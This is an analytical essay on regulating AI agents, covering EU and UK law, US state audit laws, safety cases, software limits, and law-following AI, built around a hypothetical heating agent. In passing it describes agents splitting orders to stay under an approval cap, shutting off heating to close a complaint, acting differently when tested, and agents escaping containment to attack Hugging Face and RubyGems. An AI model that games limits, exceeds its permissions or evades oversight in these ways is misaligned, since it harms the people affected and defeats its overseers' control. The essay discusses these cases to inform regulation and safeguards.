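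Drift is hard to detect because an agent's results also vary by chance. Suppose the recruitment agent rejected 40 per cent of applicants during its assessment and now rejects 52 per cent. If the property company has only 50 applicants, that means 26 rejections where it would expect 20. An unchanged agent would reject at least that many about 6 per cent of the time, so the company can't be confident that anything has changed. An integrator with records of 500 applicants would see 260 rejections instead of 200, which would almost never happen by chance. It would still have to check whether the applicants differed from those in the assessment.

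*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a provider cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if it can't trace the agent's drift. If the provider doesn't know whether the agent still behaves as it did during the assessment, it can't show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging. At a minimum, Nannini and colleagues expect providers to save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and set thresholds for reassessing it.

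The reasoning is good, but the conclusion applies only to high-risk agents, and a provider can prevent much of the drift by fixing the list of tools and clearing the agent's memory after each task. The conclusion was published in April 2026, before the Omnibus postponed the requirements it depends on, so it won't be relevant to Annex III uses until December 2027.

Even then, the Act may not apply to older products. According to Legal 500, it will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design later changes significantly. An integrator that sold its recruitment agent in 2026 could argue that the agent's accumulated memories had changed its behaviour but not its design. The agent could therefore remain outside the Act, even though the same gradual drift might keep a new agent off the market.

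### Other EU laws an agent can trigger

EU laws other than the AI Act also apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues match typical agent actions to these laws, and the table gives a selection.

| What the agent does | Law | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a customer's order and logs the conversation | GDPR | The company needs a legal basis and must limit the data it keeps |
| Reads an inbox to draft replies | ePrivacy Directive | The confidentiality of messages applies as well as the GDPR |
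| Reads smart thermostats and suggests savings | Data Act | Users can obtain the data or have it sent to another company |
| Flags a post and makes it less visible | Digital Services Act | The platform must give reasons |
| Writes code, as a program sold to customers that connects to a network | Cyber Resilience Act | The maker has had to report exploited weaknesses since September 2026, and full security duties follow in December 2027 |
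| Repairs control systems at an energy company | NIS2 Directive | The company must manage cyber risks and report serious incidents quickly |
| Suggests diagnoses from patients' notes | Medical Devices Regulation | The agent needs assessment as a medical device |

In one example, they apply the Product Liability Directive to an agent whose outdated financial advice costs a client money. This is doubtful because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

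The map shows that an agent's external effects trigger these laws, whatever its internal design. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects. A provider can do this for an agent with a few narrow tools. But an agent with a web browser and a payment card could trigger several of the laws in the table within an hour, and its provider could hardly list every action it might take with those tools. The inventory is realistic only if the provider first limits what the agent can do.

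### Three assumptions behind regulation

Reed and colleagues looked for a more general reason why existing regimes work poorly for agents. They found that the AI Act and UK laws on online platforms, data protection and financial services all rest on three assumptions that agents undermine.

Regulators assume that a firm can assess and control the risks of its own activities and of the technology it buys. With an agent, the developer and the integrator hold much of the knowledge and control this requires. Regulators also assume that people make the decisions. A rule can demand "competent" work without defining it because professionals can recognise competence in each other, but nobody has comparable experience of judging an agent. Finally, regulators assume that a firm can explain what went wrong, which allows them to find a pattern and warn other firms. But an agent may not repeat its mistake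 in the same form, and its explanation of the mistake may be unreliable.

The first assumption was never entirely true. Banks have long bought software they couldn't inspect, and UK rules already require them to get certain information and access from outsourcing firms. Agents make the problem worse because the supplier may not know the risk either, in which case a contract can't make it disclose the risk.

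Reed and colleagues add that better monitoring can increase a firm's legal exposure, because it creates evidence against the firm, whereas a firm that hardly monitors its agent can plausibly claim ignorance. If a bank finds bias through monitoring that its financial regulator required, the finding may also reveal breaches of the GDPR and trigger the bank's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act.

Suppose a lender's agent treats some customers unfairly. If the lender doesn't monitor the agent, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody else will discover the problem, and the penalty would then be €500,000, so the expected cost of not monitoring is €50,000. If the lender monitors the agent, finds the problem and has to pay €100,000, monitoring costs it more.

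A regulator can reverse this by fining firms less than €50,000 for faults they report themselves, or by penalising firms that don't monitor. The UK's data protection regulator says it takes self-reporting into account. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk agents to monitor them, so a deployer that chooses not to is already in breach. The property company has no such duty for its heating agent, so the incentive not to monitor is strongest for agents with the fewest requirements under the Act.

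### Outcome duties in data protection and finance

A duty to achieve a result seems to avoid these problems, because the regulator doesn't have to predict how an agent might fail. The GDPR imposes such duties on the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is such a decision, so the organisation remains responsible for what the agent does next.

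The Dutch tax authority blamed a poorly understood AI model for its discriminatory fraud scores. It had used the scores to recover money from benefit applicants in ways that did serious long-term damage. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority answered that an organisation which deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it, and a parliamentary inquiry agreed. European regulators also held Clearview AI responsible for automatically collecting more than three billion images of faces.

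These cases are strong evidence that regulators will reject autonomy as an excuse, although none of the systems was an agent in the full sense. They are much weaker evidence that outcome duties prevent harm, because the Dutch families could clearly claim that the authority had broken the law only after it had taken their money.

UK financial regulation goes further by also making senior managers personally responsible for their own areas. Firms must achieve outcomes set by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), such as treating customers fairly. The FCA's earlier statements suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Its Mills Review of 2026, on the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, is more cautious. Reed and colleagues quote its warning that the regulator may be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party" for the results of AI decisions,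 or to find individuals with meaningful control. The review leaves the matter to future liability reform.

This gap is mostly inside the firm. If a bank's agent moves a pensioner's savings into an unsuitable fund, the bank has failed its customer, however the agent reached the decision. It is harder to say which manager failed. One manager may have approved the agent after it passed every test, another may have chosen the supplier, and a third may have supervised staff who never saw the transfer. A regime that relies on individual managers fearing for their careers is somewhat weaker if each can show they acted sensibly.

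### How guidance turns outcomes into checklists

Guidance makes outcome duties less strict in practice. One reason is that UK regulators' enforcement policies, as Reed and colleagues found, state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance may only have to fix the problem for the future. Compliance staff then have good reason to treat the guidance as the duty itself.

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents that, according to Nannini and colleagues, includes a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects people. This is a good test because it needs no list of harmful actions. The heating agent would fail it if the tenants' data counts as sensitive, since it also reads messages from anyone and acts on them. But the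 property company could point out that a human approves orders above €200, and a lenient inspector might accept that as oversight even though nobody approves changes to the heating.

Guidance can also be out of date. Reed and colleagues report that the UK data protection regulator's main guidance on AI covers only systems from before generative AI. Firms may hesitate to invest in safeguards for agents if they don't know whether the regulator will consider those safeguards good enough. A careful firm needs guidance to know what an outcome duty requires, but it may stop thinking about the outcome once it has done everything the guidance lists.

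### Whether the AI Act is merely a set of rules

Many of the AI Act's central requirements, such as those on acceptable risk and human oversight, are open standards, although critics call the Act rule-based. Reed and colleagues acknowledge these open standards in their account of Article 26, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint that compliance becomes a tick-box activity. That complaint is a more accurate description of how regulators are likely to check compliance than of the Act's text.

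The harmonised technical standards will make the Act more like a list, because companies that follow them are presumed to comply, and most will probably prefer that to proving compliance another way. The presumption applies only once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal. Nannini and colleagues still reject the word "checklist", because the standards depend on one another and a company can't sensibly follow just one. The draft standard on risk management requires a company to take a system's autonomy into account, which an inspector can't assess with a yes-or-no check.

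They also find that the standards don't cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up between sessions, or agents that connect to tools nobody listed. For those risks, a company can't rely on a presumption of conformity and must show directly that it meets the Act's open-ended requirements. This is better for safety than presenting an incomplete list as complete, but it leaves companies without clear instructions on the risks that most distinguish agents from other software.

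The list of high-risk uses is the most rule-like part of the Act, and it determines whether any of these requirements apply. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it. Unless the Commission adds repair agents, the integrator will have to consider foreseeable risks, human oversight and later changes for the agent that screens caretakers, but not for the one that controls the boiler.

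## What could supplement or replace fixed rules

A landlord can make the boiler safer before the Commission amends its list. Companies already build limits into the software around their agents. Lawyers and engineers have also proposed training agents to obey the law, holding them to the standard of a competent person, requiring companies to argue that their systems are safe, and having regulators monitor agents as they run. Some of these measures could have kept the heating on, while others would only have helped the neighbour afterwards.

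### Limits built into software

Singapore launched its framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry (MDDI) calls the framework the first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. It is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

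IMDA recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It also prefers software limits to written instructions. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) also proposes separating tools that read from tools that act. With that separation, the heating agent could have checked the temperature in the empty flat but would have needed a person to change it.

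Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an AI agent for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets out which records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

A €200 cap on the total for each repair would have blocked the second of the three €190 orders, as long as the system identified repairs by a number the agent couldn't change. Caps suit payroll better than maintenance, though, because a company knows its salaries in advance but not what fixing a leak will cost.

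Companies can also base an agent's freedom on the risk of each task. Dayos, a business software company, scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the safest 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

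This method might not have saved the pipe, because Dayos sorts requests and a noise complaint looks harmless. The danger came from how the agent resolved the complaint. The property company would have had to sort the agent's actions instead, and treat turning off the heating as minor in July but serious during a frost.

IMDA also suggests requiring approval for unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This is more promising because nobody has to foresee the harm. If the agent had closed 300 noise complaints by sending an engineer and none by turning off the heating, the software could have stopped its first attempt to turn the heating off. But a new agent has no history to compare against, and order splitting looks normal if the agent has always done it.

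Every approval step takes up somebody's time, and reviewers who get too many requests stop reading them. Suppose the heating agent asks for approval of everything it does, and the manager gets 2,000 requests a year, ten of which she should refuse. She clicks through them quickly and catches four. If the agent asked only about unusual or expensive actions, she might get 100 requests, including seven of the bad ones, and catch six, two more than before, because she had time to read them. At €3 a request, the reviews would also cost €300 a year instead of €6,000.

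IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer, to detect when they are tired. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers are tired or that the agent makes few bad requests. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a fake request that the reviewer should reject. Tencent tries to ask its engineers fewer questions. Its coding agent can read files without asking, and an approval to edit files lasts for a whole session. But the agent asks again if a command that the user has already approved starts to look suspicious.

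The framework advises companies to block an action when nobody is available to approve it. That would have worked for the noise, which could have waited until morning, but not for a radiator leaking at 3 a.m., when the agent would need to shut off the water. Someone still has to decide in advance whether it is worse to wrongly block an action or to wrongly allow it.

Software limits mainly help with badly stated goals. Approval records also help with liability, since they show which person approved each action. Abuadbba and colleagues consider such protections necessary but not sufficient, because agents can also fail because of what they believe and how they influence one another. For example, if one agent approves another's actions, an attacker who impersonates the approving agent can get past the last check.

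IMDA's examples come mostly from the companies that built the systems. They are good evidence that these limits are practical, but weaker evidence of how much harm the limits prevent.

### Agents that follow the law

If developers could train an agent to obey the law, it might refuse to do harm that its permissions allowed. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such agents in *Law-Following AI* (2025). According to Hernandez Delgado's summary, the agents would refuse illegal actions even when their users stood to benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast them with "AI henchmen", which serve their users even when that means breaking the law. Under the proposal, agents in high-risk areas, particularly government, would have to pass a test of how well they follow the law before being deployed.

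They would also impose legal duties on the agent itself without giving it rights. Hernandez Delgado finds precedents in Spain, where investment funds and communities of flat owners are not legal persons but can be sued or fined in their own names. An agent with its own pool of money could have a similar status. As with an "electronic person", though, the neighbour could collect only what somebody had put into the pool.

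*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and describes three ways of using law. An agent could comply with the laws that would apply to a human in its position. It could use legal methods of interpretation when its instructions are unclear. Developers could also use legal concepts as models for making AI systems trustworthy and cooperative.

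The first of these would have protected the pipe, because a human caretaker must take reasonable care not to damage a neighbour's belongings. Unlike the property company's list, the law includes broad standards that cover situations nobody foresaw.

The method of interpretation could have decided what happened to the €570 repair. A textualist, who follows the wording of a rule, would find no breach because each of the three orders was below €200, while a purposivist, who considers what the rule is for, would add the orders together and call the manager.

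Kolt and colleagues argue for having AI agents obey the law mainly because law is legitimate. Companies currently write most of the principles their models follow, often with little public input, whereas democratic legislatures and courts have to answer for their decisions. Kolt and colleagues treat obedience to the law as a "lower bound", not a substitute for regulating companies, because an agent can do plenty of harm legally.

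It may also be unclear which law to follow. An agent developed in California and running on Irish servers could manage a flat in Spain for a German landlord. Somebody has to choose among these jurisdictions' laws, or teach the agent to choose. Laws that depend on intent are also hard to apply.

Hernandez Delgado's main objection is that nobody has shown law to be an easier training target than other values. An agent trained on the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit needs the same moral and social judgement that makes human values hard to teach. An agent may also learn to obey only when it detects a test, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance".

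This is a good reply to the claim that law-following is the easier problem, but a weaker argument against using law at all. If every set of principles is about equally hard to teach, developers might as well choose one that voters can change and that courts have spent centuries applying to real disputes. But an agent also has to act on what it knows, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face often failed to do. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants to combine legal training with tests for hidden disobedience, monitoring after deployment and restrictions on what the agent can do.

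Law-following is mostly a research programme so far. Kolt and colleagues find some support for it in California's and New York's laws on advanced AI, which describe certain risks as conduct that would be a crime if a human engaged in it. They know of no wider institutional backing.

### The standard of a competent human

A regulator could also judge an agent only by how well it does the job, regardless of how it reasons. Where the law demands something open-ended, such as reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Judges normally assess a person's care by imagining themselves in that person's place, which they can't do with an AI. Under this standard, they could instead hear from people who do the same work.

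The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a precedent by requiring the government to set safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The standard would help most with liability. The neighbour could ask an experienced caretaker to testify that no competent person turns off the heating during a frost to stop a noise. As with vicarious liability, the neighbour would not need to prove that the companies themselves had been careless. But Reed and colleagues propose the standard for regulators, so courts or legislators would have to extend it to claims like the neighbour's.

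The difficulty is in choosing what to compare. Suppose human caretakers and the agent each handle 40,000 repair requests, with these invented results.

| Cause of flood | Human caretakers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response to a leak | 20 | 6 |
| Heating turned off during a frost | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 14 |

The agent causes a third fewer floods, but eight of its 14 floods come from a mistake that competent people hardly ever make. The total is the better measure for deciding whether to allow the product, but compensation is better decided by looking at the individual decision, because preventing a flood elsewhere does not help the neighbour. A legislator could use both, by letting companies sell agents that are safer overall but requiring them to compensate victims of mistakes a competent person would have avoided.

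People may even accept a lower standard if human experts are scarce. Reed and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that is slightly less accurate than a specialist but much faster. In other cases, the human standard is too low. A caretaker who visits an empty flat once a week can't notice the temperature falling overnight, but an agent connected to a sensor can. Reed and colleagues expect regulators to raise the standard as AI improves, at least where they can measure performance.

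Rare accidents also make it hard to prove that an agent meets the standard. If competent caretakers cause one flood in every 5,000 shut-offs, an agent would need about 15,000 shut-offs without a flood to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse, because

0.9998¹⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A landlord with 40 shut-offs a year would need 375 years to accumulate 15,000. An integrator with 500 such landlords could do so in nine months, but might have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

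### Safety cases

With a safety case, a company has to explain why its system is safe enough, instead of showing that it met the requirements on a checklist. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them in the past.

The integrator's safety case might claim that the heating agent will not let an empty flat freeze, and support the claim with three arguments:

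- The boiler's controller keeps the flat at 8°C or above, whatever the agent commands. Engineers sent 1,000 shut-off commands in a test, and the temperature never fell below the limit.
- The agent cannot change the controller's settings, as its list of permissions shows.
- If the boiler fails, a sensor alerts a plumber. The integrator tests the alert every month.

A reviewer could then ask about a pipe in an outside wall, far from the sensor, and the integrator would have to answer. Preparing the case might have shown the integrator that its real product had no minimum temperature. The document would also have helped with liability and explanation by recording which dangers the integrator knew about and what was supposed to prevent them.

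*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal left out companies that build products on those models, so it would not have covered the heating agent's integrator. The developer could hardly have made the case for the integrator, because it did not know about the building.

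Sam Altman called for something similar in his statement to the UN Security Council in September 2026, with OpenAI making its safety case before it trains a model. Requiring the case that early makes sense because the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, so a safety case required only before public release would have come too late. But the developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, so it would have to argue from earlier models and from the strength of its containment, which failed in July.

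Because companies write their own safety cases, they may look for evidence that supports a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. AI developers have much less experience to rely on, and their models may behave differently in tests than in use.

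### Independent audits

An outside auditor may question assumptions that a company's own staff no longer notice. Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The Act was signed in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Act otherwise resembles California's and New York's laws.

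The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's requirements for safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage catastrophic risks.

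Auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts of interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act.

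These audits will make it harder for a developer to promise one thing and do another, but they may help less when the promise itself is weak. If a framework doesn't cover what happens when agents start communicating without permission, a developer could comply with it and still have an incident like the one in July. The developer also hires the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

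Penalties are modest too. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue, and a smaller share for bigger companies. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

The Act would have changed nothing in the heating case, because it doesn't apply to the landlord or a small integrator, and a burst pipe is not a catastrophe. A similar audit of integrators could be useful if the auditor tested the product as well as checking the paperwork, but a start-up might struggle to afford an audit every year.

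### Supervision by AI and incident reports

An agent can change a lot between annual audits. Reed and colleagues want regulators to observe AI systems in operation, with real-time access to logs, test results and documentation, and perhaps the authority to suspend a system. They think regulators would have to automate this monitoring because people could not read that much material. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA develop a supervisory system that uses AI agents.

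Such a system could reveal patterns that no single company can see. Suppose again that an update to the heating agent raises the risk of a flood tenfold, to one in 500 shut-offs. A landlord with 40 shut-offs a year would still have a 92 per cent chance of no floods that year. A supervisor that received data from 500 such landlords would see about three floods a month instead of one every three months. The integrator might see the same increase, but it would have a reason not to disclose it. If the fault was in a model that several integrators used, each would see only some of the floods.

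Continuous supervision would also weaken companies' incentive to monitor as little as possible, because they can't credibly claim ignorance of data they send to their regulator.

However, the supervising agents would also make mistakes, as METR's AI analysts did. If a system checked a million runs a day and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, people would still have 1,000 false alarms to investigate every day.

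Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the necessary expertise, and suggest that the law might require major AI providers to analyse the risks instead. These providers understand the technology best, but they also have the most to lose from unfavourable findings. The UK Treasury can already bring such providers under financial supervision by designating them as critical if their failure could threaten financial stability. Designated providers must submit annual self-assessments and run emergency scenario tests.

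No regulator supervises small landlords this closely, and few tenants would want a government computer reading their messages to prevent burst pipes. Incident reporting is less intrusive because companies send information only after something has gone wrong. SB 315 requires that critical safety incidents be reported to state officials, according to DLA Piper (2026).

The flood would be far too small to count. But if integrators had to report such accidents to a shared register, others could learn that an agent may close a complaint by switching something off, and could add a minimum temperature before the next winter. The report would have to describe the shortcut as well as the command, since another agent might take the same shortcut with a lift or an alarm.

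Companies can report only what they have detected. For example, independent researchers linked the attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents only some time after it happened. Companies may also stay silent if a report exposes them to a penalty. US aviation deals with this by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days.

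### How much the proposals depend on fixed rules

| Proposal | Main problem it addresses | Effect in the heating case | Status | Fixed rules it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software limits | Misstated goals | Could have stopped the split orders and the shut-off | In use | The limits are themselves rules |
| Law-following agents | Misstated goals | Might have made the agent refuse both actions | Mostly research | Software limits in case training fails |
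| Human standard | Liability | An easier claim for the neighbour | UK law for automated vehicles, proposed for agents | A duty to keep records |
| Safety cases | Misstated goals, and explaining how the system works | Might have exposed the missing minimum temperature | Used in other industries, proposed for advanced AI | Who must submit one, and when |
| Independent audits | Liability, by providing evidence of carelessness | None under the Illinois law | Enacted, starting in 2028 | Written commitments to audit |
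| Supervision by AI | Explanation, by finding patterns across companies | Might have revealed floods in other buildings | Recommended for UK finance | Access to data, and thresholds for an alarm |
| Incident reports | Explanation, by sharing causes | Would have helped the next landlord | Enacted for large developers | What to report, and by when |

All of these proposals keep some fixed rules, but most of the rules in the last column apply to companies rather than to an agent's choices. A legislator can require a company to keep a record of every tool call for two years, or to report a flood within three days, without predicting what the agent will do. It is also fairly easy to check whether a company has followed such rules.

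Companies can exploit gaps in these rules as well. An integrator that has to report floods caused by its agent could record them as plumbing faults, which would be partly accurate. The regulator would then need someone to compare the reports with the logs and the neighbours' insurance claims.

Software limits are the only proposal in the table that the property company could have adopted by itself before the frost. In an afternoon, it could have set a minimum temperature and a spending cap for each repair, if the integrator's product had allowed it. A small landlord can't retrain a model, and probably wouldn't know how to judge a safety case if the integrator sent one. It depends on its suppliers, the courts or the state for the other measures.
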